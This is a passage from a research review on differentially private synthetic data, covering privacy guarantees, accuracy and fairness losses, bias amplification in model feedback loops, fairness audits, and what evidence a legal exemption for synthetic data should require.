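Kulynych and colleagues also show that a single pair of ε and δ overstates the risk from many real systems. For the most common kinds of noise, researchers can calculate how well the best possible attack performs at every false positive rate, which gives a lower maximum for the attacker's success than the formulas above. The US Census Bureau's state-level data from the 2020 census have an ε of 10.6 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard conversion, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points.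 Under the new method, the worst case is 52 points. If the attacker wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and has no other useful information, the increase is less than 0.001 points.

More exact limits also let a data holder use less noise. In a text classification test, the new calculation allowed about 20% less noise at the same risk, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

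The figure for the rare disease depends on what the attacker already knew, so data holders can make a release look safer than it is by assuming the attacker knows little. A neighbor who has seen patient 8 at the clinic starts with a much better chance than one in 10,000. Kulynych and colleagues warn about this and suggest using the worst case for high-risk public releases.

### One person or one record

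Differential privacy protects "one person's data", and the data holder decides what counts as one person's data. Many researchers treat each row as a separate person, which is fine for the clinic's table but not for a bank's list of payments. If ε covers one row, someone with k rows has a guarantee of only k × ε, because removing that person means removing k rows. The Czech bank in the MIDST contest had about 190 transactions per client, so an ε of 0.1 per transaction, which looks strong, would be about 19 for an average client.

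A bank can solve this by defining D and D′ to differ in all of a client's rows and capping how many rows each client contributes. The bank then has to add more noise or discard rows from its busiest clients.

Free text is harder to protect, because facts about one person may be scattered over many documents. Kulynych and colleagues say that developers who train language models on internet text often can't protect all of a person's data together, so they protect each document separately. If a patient's illness appears in both her own notes and her sister's, each note would have a guarantee, but the guarantee for the fact that she is ill would be weaker.

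### Lost accuracy and lost patients

*Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight generators on five datasets. The researchers trained prediction models on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The table shows results for AIM, one of the two most accurate generators, and for the diffusion model TabDDPM. The scores run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

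| Dataset | Trained on real data | AIM, ε = 0.2 | AIM, ε = 1 | AIM, ε = 5 | TabDDPM, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Employment | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Bank | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Particle physics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Loans | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

With AIM at ε = 1, the loss ranges from 0.01 to 0.08, which many users would accept. Raising ε to 5 reduces it surprisingly little. Much of the remaining loss therefore probably comes from AIM's reliance on a limited set of small tables rather than from the noise.

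TabDDPM, one of the best generators without differential privacy, becomes one of the worst when it is added. When Chen and colleagues trained it with noise, it never learned the data properly. A hospital that wants a strong guarantee may therefore have to change its generator, and can't assume that turning on a privacy option will reduce accuracy only slightly.

Synthetic data that gives good predictions can also have other errors. On the loan data, AIM's average error for pairs of columns at ε = 5 was 0.29, compared with 0.10 for a separate sample of real data. A lender predicting defaults might not notice this error, but an economist studying how two of the columns are related could get the wrong answer.

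*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) is more encouraging. It describes using AIM to prepare behavioral health data for public release while keeping the data highly useful. AIM lets a data holder specify which relationships matter most and allocates more of the privacy budget to them. This works well if the holder can predict what researchers will ask.

Differential privacy does the most damage to data on rare cases. To keep noise from swamping small counts, Chen and colleagues merge categories into "rare" if their noisy count is less than three times the noise's standard deviation. With the clinic's noise at ε = 1, that threshold would be about 8.5, more than its total number of patients, so every diagnosis would probably be merged. A large hospital's data would keep asthma and diabetes but usually lose any disease with only a handful of patients. Better software can't fully avoid this, because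 a strong guarantee has to stop any one patient's record from putting a disease into the output.

### False findings

Researchers often analyze synthetic data as if it were real. Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?*, tested whether this produces false findings. They drew two groups of imaginary patients from the same distribution, made synthetic versions of the data and ran a standard test for a difference between the groups, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The test should report a difference 5% of the time by chance.

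Three generators based on noisy counts produced far too many false findings when ε was below 5. With 20,000 source records, two of the three were reliable down to ε = 1, but the third's rate of false findings exceeded 5% even at ε = 10. In one example with 500 records and ε = 0.1, the real data showed no sign of a difference between patients (p = 0.90), but privacy noise made the synthetic data show an apparently overwhelming one (p = 0.00002).

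A fourth generator, which smooths the counts toward equality, kept false findings under control but usually hid real differences too, unless the source data were large and ε was at least 5. A generative adversarial network also gave many false findings, and more as the privacy protection got weaker. Weaker protection means less noise, so noise can't explain that pattern, and the network itself was probably distorting the data.

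Montoya Perez and colleagues also ran a differentially private version of the test directly on the original data, and its false findings stayed close to 5% at every ε. The risk therefore comes from ignoring the noise. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) finds that ignoring the noise also makes confidence intervals too narrow, and gives a correction.

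Such corrections account for the uncertainty, which can be very large. *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (2026) estimates three treatment effects from a single synthetic release. Its 95% intervals contained the true answer in essentially every trial, so they were wider than necessary. In a study of job training, the typical error at ε = 1 was almost $7,000. An analyst who instead asked the data holder for private answers would use up more of the privacy budget with each question, so one synthetic release may still be better for someone with many questions.

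A data holder can help by publishing the noisy statistics as well as the synthetic records. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the records are generated from those statistics. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) uses one noisy statistic both to generate data and to calculate how uncertain the results are.

### Smaller groups

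The same amount of noise distorts a small count more than a large one. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) gives an illustrative table in which the count of Black women changes from 47 to 46 and the count of Black men from 13 to 10. The error is 2% for the women and 23% for the men.

Noise can also increase or decrease a group's share of the data. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, found that PrivBayes, a generator based on noisy counts, made small groups larger. One reason is that it sets negative counts to zero. At the clinic, with ε = 1, this adds an average of one imaginary patient to each empty cell, but only about 0.2 to a cell with three real patients. PATE-GAN, which trains its network on noisy votes about which records look real, made small groups smaller, and in some tests it almost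 stopped producing the smaller group.

Prediction models trained on the synthetic data tended to lose more accuracy on small groups, or to become more erratic on them, whether the synthetic data made those groups larger or smaller. The extra patients that PrivBayes generated didn't help, presumably because they were mostly noise.

These generators are now old, and later comparisons have found that MST treats groups more evenly than adversarial networks do. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) say in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* that privacy noise is likely to favor majority groups, but that nobody can predict its effect in general because it depends on the generator. They propose fitting a separate model to each group. Each person belongs to only one group, so every model can use nearly the full privacy budget without the budgets adding up. The drawback is that a small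 group's model has to learn everything from that group's few records, including patterns the group shares with everyone else.

A developer can also try to correct the unfairness afterwards. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested eight standard corrections on data from AIM and MST, with ε from 0.05 to 20. The noise could widen gaps between groups, and the corrections partly closed them. Giving some training records more weight reliably narrowed differences in how often each group got a favorable prediction, but reduced accuracy. Adjusting a finished model's decisions generally gave a better balance between fairness and accuracy.

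In the main experiments, though, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned those adjustments on separate real records, which the privacy guarantee didn't cover. A developer with only the synthetic file would have to tune them on synthetic records too, and a developer with real records also needs to protect the people in those records.

### Software that breaks the guarantee

A program provides differential privacy only if it does what the proof assumes. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro found and fixed a bug in an open-source version of PrivBayes that violated its privacy guarantee. They called the bug "industry-wide". Other audits have found programs that take the list of possible values from the source data, the mistake that would expose patient 8 at the clinic's first step. Audits have also found programs that leak information through the way computers round decimal numbers. A customer who sees only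 the synthetic records would be unlikely to notice these errors.

Auditors look for such errors by attacking a program under conditions that make leaks easiest to detect. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych used a dataset of ten identical records, with or without an eleventh that differed in every column. They fitted 10,000 generators at ε = 1 and a fairly loose δ of 0.01, and their attacker saw both the synthetic data and the noisy counts. Given the noise that MST and AIM add, an attack with a 1% false positive rate should catch at most about 3.0% of members. The measured leakage corresponded to at least 2.9%, just within that limit.

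That result is reassuring about the noise, but the auditors fixed the choice of tables in advance, so they didn't test whether AIM and MST choose tables privately. Earlier audits at ε = 1 had often measured no leakage. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych attribute this to a poor method of setting the attack's threshold, so those audits would have made a program with a subtle bug look safe.

### Whether the limits are too pessimistic

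Few real attackers have the advantages that the definition assumes. Auditors often can't get close to the theoretical limit unless they have full access to the model and the source dataset contains only a few records. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that differential privacy may therefore overstate the realistic risk. Kulynych goes further in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published by the European health data project SYNTHIA, saying that values of ε as high as 100 often limit practical attacks well.

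This is a reasonable defense of the Census Bureau's 10.6, and it suggests that a modest amount of noise is much better than none. The noise blurs the details that attacks rely on, even when the formal limit is too loose to prove that it does.

But at ε = 100, the protection no longer comes from the guarantee. In one of Kulynych and colleagues' tests, even their tighter limit no longer ruled anything out once ε reached about 35. Beyond that point, a hospital can only report that the attacks it tried have failed, which it could also do for a generator with no added noise.

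## Whether synthetic data reduces or amplifies bias

A lender might ask for lighter bias requirements because it believes synthetic training data make its model fairer. Sometimes they do, but in other cases the generator reproduces discrimination from the source data or represents some groups less accurately than others.

### Four ways a disparity can arise or grow

Suppose a hospital fits a generator to the records of 10,000 heart attack patients, 500 of whom belong to a small ethnic group.

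The generator may copy a disparity from its source data. If doctors sent 60% of majority patients for surgery but only 40% of equally ill minority patients, accurate synthetic records will show the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* makes this point about patients whom medicine already serves badly, noting that a generator learns a discriminatory pattern just as it learns a medical fact.

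It may also produce too few members of the small group, say 450 in 10,000 instead of 500.

Even if a generator produces the right number of people from a small group, it may make their patterns too similar to the majority's. Suppose 80% of majority patients had chest pain, but only 40% of the small group did. If the generator preserves the overall rate of chest pain but not the difference between groups, about 78% of the synthetic patients in both groups will have it. A triage tool trained on those records will rely too heavily on chest pain and miss many of the small group's heart attacks.

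Errors can compound when people train new generators on the output of old ones. If a small group of 500 shrinks by a tenth each time, it falls to 450 after one round and to about 295 after five.

Copied bias comes from the source data, while the other three errors come from the generator. To tell them apart, a researcher can train one model on real records and another on synthetic records, then test both on real records that neither has used. If only the second model performs badly for the small group, the generator caused the error. But this comparison can miss copied discrimination, because the real test records may contain it too.

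The answer also depends on how the researcher measures fairness.

| Measure | What it compares between groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic (or statistical) parity | The share of people who get the favorable prediction |
| Equal opportunity | The share of qualified people who get it |
| Equalized odds | That share, and also the share of unqualified people who get it |
| Accuracy gap | How often the model is right |

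*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes a direct test of whether language models copy bias from their examples into synthetic data. The researchers put biased records among the examples they showed the models, which then generated synthetic tables. They trained classifiers on those tables to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The classifiers' gaps in statistical parity and equal opportunity grew as the share of biased examples rose. Training a classifier on the tables removed only part of the bias.

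### Generators that describe some groups badly

Andrey and colleagues looked for disparities that the generator itself had caused. They used nearly 490,000 US census survey records, with about ten white people for every Black person. They trained some models to predict income from real records and others from synthetic records, then tested both on real people's records.

The table shows results for AIM and MST without privacy noise. The error measures how much the synthetic and real distributions of pairs of columns differ, on a scale from 0 to 100. AUC measures how well a model ranks high earners above low earners, and the loss of AUC is how many points it drops when the model learns from synthetic records instead of real ones.

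| Result | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, error | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, loss of AUC | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| MST, error | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, loss of AUC | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

Both generators were much less accurate for Black people. Small samples differ more by chance, but chance can't explain most of this, because the error for Black people fell to about 3 when Andrey and colleagues fitted a separate AIM model to each group.

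The effect on predictions was different. With AIM, predictions worsened slightly more for Black people than for white people, but all the losses were small. With MST, they worsened more for women than for men of either race. Using separate models made MST's records more accurate for Black men but doubled that group's loss of AUC, from 8.0 to 16.2. A vendor that reports only how closely its records match each group's real data could therefore miss harm to the people a model will be used to assess.

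Artificial data let Andrey and colleagues vary one cause at a time. Every generator described a group less accurately when that group made up a tenth of the records instead of half. Generators that could represent only simple relationships also did worse on a group whose data had more complex ones. AIM handled the complex relationships when the groups were equal in size, but when the complex group was also small, it seemed to fit a structure that suited the majority, which is the same smoothing as in the chest pain example.

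A generator can also produce too many members of a group. *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that synthetic versions of the cohort consistently contained too many women. The researchers also suspected that the generator had exaggerated differences between the sexes, because models trained on synthetic patients predicted real patients' sex better than models trained on real patients predicted synthetic patients' sex. That evidence is weak, because exaggerated differences should have made synthetic patients' sex easy to predict for models trained on real ones.

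### Models trained on other models' output

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, ran the best-known experiments on how bias compounds. They used two datasets of face photographs and two of digit images, which they colored to create artificial majority and minority groups. They trained chains of up to 40 models, each learning from the output of the one before, and tested the classifiers on real images they had held back.

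In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from labels supplied by the previous one. Accuracy at recognizing digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On the harder digits, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds both grew by about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. On the FairFace dataset, the equalized odds gap also grew by about 0.2 within ten generations, while accuracy fell from 57% to the level of guessing. Unequal numbers in the source data can't easily explain that result, because FairFace has fairly even numbers of people by race and gender.

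In the other set, each image generator learned from the previous generator's images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group eventually disappeared from the output. On FairFace, the images got much worse but the groups stayed balanced. Wyllie and colleagues found it hard to predict which group would come to dominate.

The researchers describe their setup as a worst case, because each model learned only from the one before it. When they mixed in an equal amount of real data, the decline slowed greatly. Balancing the groups in each training batch often helped too, but not on the FairFace dataset when the generator had failed to produce enough convincing faces of some races.

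How fast bias grows also depends on how a model chooses its output. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a dataset are women. A model that picks genders in the same proportions as the data will make about 70% of its nurses women, while one that always picks the most likely gender will make all of them women. *Data Feedback Loops* similarly reports that the amount of amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

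Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias compounds when a language model is repeatedly trained on its own text. They first trained a small model on about 28,000 real biographies. Then, five times over, they had it continue the openings of real biographies and trained it on the results. After each round, they gave it real biographies and asked it to choose each person's job from two options. Their main measure combines the equal opportunity gaps between men and women across 28 jobs.

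| Round | Gender gap | Right job chosen | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 80% | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 81% | 42% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 80% | 36% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 82% | 34% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 77% | 32% |

The model's errors increasingly followed stereotypes already in the real biographies. It became relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors. The bias therefore came from the source data, and training on synthetic text amplified it.

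Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before the usual signs of decline appear. The table only partly supports this. The gap grew in the first round, when the knowledge score hardly changed, but the largest jump came after that score had fallen by several points. They also note that the model got better at predicting its training text, but that text changed each round and may simply have become more predictable.

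In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gender gap rose to 18.8 in the second round, then returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model chose the right job only 72% of the time, and its knowledge score was about what guessing would achieve. A model that guessed at random would have no gender gap, so a shrinking gap doesn't always mean the model has improved.

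A hospital that fits one generator to real records and publishes one file isn't in a feedback loop, so the later rounds have little bearing on it and the first is more relevant. In all four of Proskurina and colleagues' setups, a single round of training on synthetic biographies raised the gap, to between 15.8 and 17.5. This is reason for caution about even one use of synthetic text, although the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

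### Adding records for small groups

The most encouraging results from generating extra records come from medical images. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes training classifiers on synthetic chest X-rays before further training. The classifiers outperformed a baseline for seven of eight combinations of sex and race in one X-ray collection and for all eight in another.

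Improving results for every group can still widen the gap between the best- and worst-served groups if the best-served group gains the most. The researchers also measured this gap. For combinations of sex and age, their method had the smallest gap in three of four collections.

*FairGen* (2026) shows that training an image generator for fairness can narrow the gap between groups, mostly by improving the weaker group's results. With images from a standard generator, a chest X-ray classifier had an AUC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. With images from the generator trained for fairness, the men's AUC rose to 0.74. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) also reports gains over an earlier generator in the subgroups where that generator had done worst.

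There is similar evidence for patient records. Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, used the records of 7,535 intensive care patients with low blood pressure or sepsis. They trained their generator on all the patients but used it to produce extra records only for the underrepresented group. They report that this made models fairer for Black patients and for female patients.

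Training on data from all groups helps when their illnesses follow similar patterns, but it risks smoothing out the differences between them when they don't. Marchesi and colleagues also evaluated race and sex separately, so a benefit for Black patients and for women doesn't show that Black women benefit.

The choice of generator mattered a great deal. On the same data, an older generative adversarial network kept producing a narrow range of patients, and SMOTE did not cover the full range of real patients. Either method could have corrected the number of Black patients without representing them well.

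Extra records can also do harm. In a test by its developers, *SynthCraft*, an AI assistant for generating health data, added synthetic people from particular ethnic groups to a US health survey. With every generator tested, models trained on the enlarged data were worse at predicting who reported having had a heart attack, both overall and within subgroups. The original model already worked about equally well for every group, so there was little disparity to correct, and the extra records mostly added errors.

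An average can hide this harm. If accuracy rises by 2 points for 95% of patients and falls by 10 points for the other 5%, overall accuracy still rises by 1.4 points. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* says that reviews of health research have found cases where careless augmentation hurt small groups while overall results improved.

*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* concludes that nobody has yet established when synthetic data reduce bias and when they amplify it. These studies suggest part of an answer: extra records are most likely to help when a model does badly on a group because it has seen too few accurate examples, and when the generator has learned what distinguishes that group.

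### Balanced counts and biased labels

Generating more records can't correct bias if the existing records are wrong. Suppose a bank has records of 9,000 men and 1,000 women who were equally likely to repay a loan, but its staff rated 80% of the men as good risks and only 50% of the women. Generating 8,000 synthetic records of women would make the numbers equal but wouldn't correct the ratings.

| | Men | Women before | Women after |
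|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Rated good risks | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrongly rated bad risks, compared with men | None | 300 | 2,700 |

The file now has as many women as men, but it also has nine times as many unfair ratings as before, so a model trained on it learns from more examples of the staff's prejudice. If the model reproduced the ratings perfectly, an auditor who treated them as correct would find no equal opportunity gap, because the model would approve everyone the staff had rated a good risk. A demographic parity test would show the 30-point gap.

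*FairTabGen* (2025) changed the racial balance of hospital records, reducing the majority group by about 30% and increasing the minority by about 31%. The paper sensibly measured fairness separately instead of inferring it from the new counts.

To correct the ratings themselves, a developer can build a fairness rule into the generator, such as requiring that women and men receive good ratings equally often. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), which generates tables with decision trees, significantly improved statistical parity on standard test datasets while keeping predictions about as accurate.

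Statistical parity is a sensible aim for the bank, because the women were as likely to repay as the men. It would be a poor aim for a breast cancer test, since far more women than men have the disease. The developer has to decide which differences are unfair, because the source data doesn't show which ones are.

A model trained on fair data can still be unfair when it is used on other people, so *Beyond Privacy* (2023) went too far in claiming that a publisher of fair datasets could guarantee the fairness of any model trained on them. Suppose the bank's corrected file gives women and men the same incomes and the same ratings, and a model learns to approve anyone who earns over $40,000. The model is fair to the people in the file, but in a town where women earn less, it will reject more women, including many who would have repaid.

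The *FairDiffuseVQVAE* paper (2026), which presents another fairness-aware generator, warns that a model trained on corrected data may look fair while it operates in a biased world. It advises against treating synthetic data as a complete solution and recommends checking the model for fairness as well. Correcting a file also makes it less useful to investigators, because it no longer shows how the bank treated women.

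### Audits on synthetic data

Auditors often lack the data they need because a bank may not record its customers' race or may not be allowed to share it. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) propose combining two incomplete tables. The bank's table might list savings, occupation and loan outcomes, while a census table lists occupation and race. The auditor uses occupation as the link to generate synthetic customers with all four attributes, then runs the bank's model on them, so nobody has to hold a real table that contains both loan outcomes and race.

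Ramineni and colleagues tested whether bias audits on synthetic data match audits on real people. They split three real datasets in two, rebuilt them synthetically, and compared the audit results, which were mostly close. In the best case, racial gaps in predictions of reoffending agreed to three decimal places. Age gaps in a German credit dataset matched less closely.

The method has to assume how the two tables are related, and the simplest assumption is that, within an occupation, savings and loan outcomes are unrelated to race. If Black teachers have less savings than white teachers and the bank's model rejects people with low savings, the synthetic customers won't show that the model rejects Black teachers more often. In one test, the column linking the tables was "relationship", whose values include husband and wife, so it nearly revealed people's sex. A real auditor may not have such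 an informative column.

*Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* proposes that an auditor who receives real records could make a synthetic version with differential privacy and then delete the originals. The researchers generated 100 synthetic versions of each of three datasets at ε = 1 and compared six fairness measures on the real and synthetic records, using five prediction models. The average difference was below 0.1 for every model, and they concluded that the synthetic data were a good approximation.

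Individual results give much less reason for confidence. One income model gave men and women the favorable prediction at rates that differed by 19 percentage points on real data but only 1 point on synthetic data. In another case, synthetic data overstated the gap. A model that predicted reoffending had true positive rates for men and women that differed by 2 points on real data and 8 points on synthetic data.

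An average difference below 0.1 is weak evidence that the synthetic audit was accurate, because most of the real gaps were small. For the income model, the synthetic audit was wrong by 0.077 on average. An auditor who reported a gap of zero on every measure, without looking at any data, would have been wrong by 0.092. The synthetic audit was also only slightly better than reporting zero for the other four models.

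The generator mainly preserved patterns within single columns and between a limited set of column pairs, so it may have lost links between sex and the columns that the models used. Men and women would then look more alike to a model than they are. When the researchers set the generator to preserve the link between sex and the outcome, the synthetic data became more accurate. An auditor can do this only after deciding which groups to check.

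An audit is especially likely to mislead when the same generator supplies both the training and the test data. Suppose the triage tool in the chest pain example flags everyone with chest pain. It looks fair on synthetic patients, where it catches 78% of heart attacks in both groups, but on real patients it catches 80% in the majority and 40% in the small group. Wyllie and colleagues saw something similar in their chains of classifiers. When they judged each classifier by its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost 100% accurate with no equalized odds gap, but tests on real images showed a decline.

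Synthetic test data may still help an auditor decide which groups most need a test on real data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found that synthetic patients from minority groups could help rank groups by how well a classifier worked for them, but could not give reliable estimates of the size of the gaps. Geradts (2026) went further in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, checking measurements made with synthetic faces against real ones and publishing only group averages for the real people.

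That further step is hardest for the smallest groups. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, a study of mental health care for Aboriginal women around childbirth, tested its models on real women but had too few to check fairness by age, language or community. Adding synthetic women would not have solved this. If a model is right about 16 of 20 real people, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Testing it on 2,000 synthetic people from a generator fitted to those 20 might give 80%, with a margin of error of only 2 points, but that margin would apply to the synthetic people and not the real group.

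## What evidence an exemption should require

A legislature could exempt synthetic files that meet set conditions instead of exempting synthetic data as a class. A hospital whose file met them would get most of the certainty of a safe harbor, but the conditions would depend on what the file reveals and who receives it. Regulators and researchers have already worked out parts of such a test.

### Existing models

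HIPAA's expert route requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to find that anticipated recipients have only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone, and to document the analysis. Network for Public Health Law (2020) says experts often consider how easily someone could link the records to a source that names people. That test suits real records better than synthetic ones, because a synthetic record may match a real person by coincidence. According to Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*, HHS gives no number for "very small" and no expiry date for a finding, though a finding may need review as technology changes. Experts need no particular degree or certificate, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*, and the rule in the eCFR doesn't require them to be independent of the hospital.

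The *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024, revised July 2026) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission is advice, not law. It sets out five steps: know the data, prepare them, generate the synthetic version, assess the risk of re-identification, and manage the remaining risk. In the fourth step, the data holder simulates attacks on the synthetic version and generates a new one if the attacks succeed too often.

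*A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports what 13 privacy specialists agreed on after three rounds of anonymous voting. The panel made ten recommendations, most of them about how to measure membership and attribute inference. It rejected similarity scores alone as evidence of privacy. Experts from regulators in six countries, including Singapore and South Korea (which also has guidance on synthetic data), commented on the background report but did not vote.

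| Model | What the holder must show | Who judges | Threshold | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA expert determination | Anticipated recipients are very unlikely to identify anyone | An expert, possibly on the hospital's staff | "Very small" | No expiry date |
| PDPC's guide | Simulated attacks rarely succeed | The holder or its vendor | The holder sets its own | Periodic reviews, especially of public files |
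| Pilgram and colleagues' panel | Membership and attribute attacks gain little | The holder | None agreed | No period set |

Guidance on differential privacy has the same gap. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, helps buyers evaluate vendors' privacy promises. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make re-identification impossible. But Pilgram and colleagues note that the guidelines leave the choice of epsilon open.

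### Borrowed thresholds

The best-known limit on re-identification risk is 0.09. According to PDPC, the European Medicines Agency recommends it as the maximum when companies publish clinical data on medicines. Health Canada uses the same figure, and an international standard gives a range of examples that includes it.

If at least eleven people in a file of real records share the same age, sex and town, someone who picks one of their records at random has at most a one-in-eleven chance, or 0.09, of picking the right one. A synthetic file has no real records to count in this way. PDPC lists the 0.09 threshold as a precedent but warns that the calculation for synthetic data is very different.

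Some researchers use a threshold of 0.2 for membership inference. The threshold applies to the attacker's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that belong to members with the share of members the attacker flags. The score is rescaled so that guessing without the synthetic data gets 0 and a perfect attack gets 1.

This threshold can miss a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 15% of members and flags no one else, roughly as Ward, Wang and Cheng's attack did in its best case. Its F1 score is 0.26. If the source data cover 20% of the population, flagging everyone scores 0.33, so the attack scores worse than flagging everyone and the file passes. If the data cover 1% of the population, flagging everyone scores only 0.02, the attack's rescaled score is about 0.25, and the file fails. The attacker is equally certain about the people it flags in both cases.

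Pilgram and colleagues' panel did not endorse the 0.2 threshold. Its median vote was 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the study classifies as a consensus on uncertainty. A law that set either number today would rest more on precedent than on evidence of what is safe.

A regulator could still require the holder to choose a limit before generating the data. The research agency A*STAR recommends this in PDPC's guide, because a holder that sees the results first can easily find a limit that its file meets.

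### Who might attack, and with what

To compare the possible requirements, imagine a hospital with records on 20,000 patients. It fits a generator to 16,000 of the records (the source data) and keeps the other 4,000 for testing, the 80/20 split that PDPC gives as an example. One patient in the source data has porphyria. An ethnic minority makes up 2% of each set, or 320 people in the source data and 80 in the test set.

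The easiest requirement to meet is a statement of who will receive the file, whether they can also query the generator, and what an attacker might already know. Nobody can interpret a test result without this. Pilgram and colleagues recommend listing the columns an attacker could plausibly know, such as age, sex and town. A hospital that assumes the attacker knows every column may underestimate the risk, because in the study's simulations, the estimated membership risk fell on average as the attack used more columns.

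The hospital should also say which people the attacker is trying to classify. Suppose a dataset covers only patients with HIV. Most privacy tests mix people in the dataset with others from the same population, so every candidate has HIV and correctly guessing who is in the dataset reveals nothing new about anyone's status. The usual worry is that an employer could check job applicants, most of whom don't have HIV, and learn that one of them does. Pilgram and colleagues found that researchers often run the first kind of test but describe the result as if it measured the second risk.

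A holder could make any file look safe by describing a weak attacker. A regulator could prevent this by setting the minimum attacker capability that holders must assume for each type of release. For a public file, for example, the minimum could be a skilled attacker with similar real records. This would also spare small organizations from inventing a threat model.

### Attacks on every patient

Ward and colleagues recommend running many membership attacks and reporting the highest true positive rate any of them reaches at a fixed false positive rate. Measuring very low false positive rates requires many non-members. With 4,000 non-members, the hospital can measure a rate of 0.1%, or four false alarms. If an attack flags none of the 4,000, its real false positive rate is probably below 0.075%.

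Keeping the best of a dozen results slightly exaggerates the leak. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the attack and its cutoff on half of the patients and reporting the attack's results on the other half.

Sources disagree about whose records testers should attack. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, says in PDPC's guide that a random sample may understate the risk and that testers can instead choose people with rare values. Pilgram and colleagues' panel wants holders to test every record, because nobody knows in advance who is vulnerable. For example, a patient's age and job may be unusual but have little connection with her diagnosis, so an attacker could recognize her without being able to infer her illness.

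The hospital can run attacks that need little compute and no shadow models on all 16,000 patients. It can then run the more compute-intensive attacks on the patients who scored highest, those with rare values, and a random sample to check whether the first attacks missed anyone. The hospital should report how many people an attacker could identify with confidence, since an average would hide the risk to the porphyria patient.

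These tests are worth requiring because they can show that a generator is unsafe before anyone publishes its output. However, they take time and can't prove that a better attack won't succeed.

### What an attacker could infer

For attribute inference, the panel recommends comparing the attacker's success on people in the source data with their success on people outside it. The hospital already has 4,000 patients for this and doesn't need to refit the generator. A*STAR's version in PDPC's guide adds a third attack that ignores the synthetic file and guesses. If guessing works best, the test is faulty or the synthetic data are too poor to test, so the hospital can't claim to have passed.

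The panel would treat a gain as unacceptable only if the attacker's accuracy also reaches a certain threshold. This avoids alarm over a rise from 1% to 3%. But an attacker whose confidence that someone has HIV rises from 10% to 45% may do harm, even though the guess is still more likely to be wrong than right. The threshold should therefore be lower for more sensitive information.

*Should we synthesize more than we need* tested only membership inference, on the grounds that no existing implementation measured meaningful attribute disclosure. That is a good argument against writing a pass mark into law now, but not against requiring the comparison, which Golob and colleagues ran with ordinary prediction software.

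The comparison can also miss a leak that affects one person. For the few patients who look most exposed, the hospital should refit the generator leaving out one patient at a time, as the EDPB suggests when an inference is hard to trace.

### A statement of the privacy budget

A hospital that claims differential privacy should publish its epsilon and delta, and say whether the guarantee covers a patient or only a visit. It should also add up the privacy budgets of all its releases from the same patients. Precedents are of little help in choosing a limit, since the budgets listed in PDPC's guide range from an epsilon of 2.0 for Apple's health data to 17.14 for the person file of the 2020 US census.

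Pilgram and colleagues' panel would require the same attack tests for differentially private synthetic data as for any other synthetic data, unless epsilon is close to zero. That seems too strict when epsilon is 1. If delta is zero, an attack with a 1% false positive rate can correctly flag at most 2.7% of the people in the training data, so a test could find a larger leak only if the software is broken.

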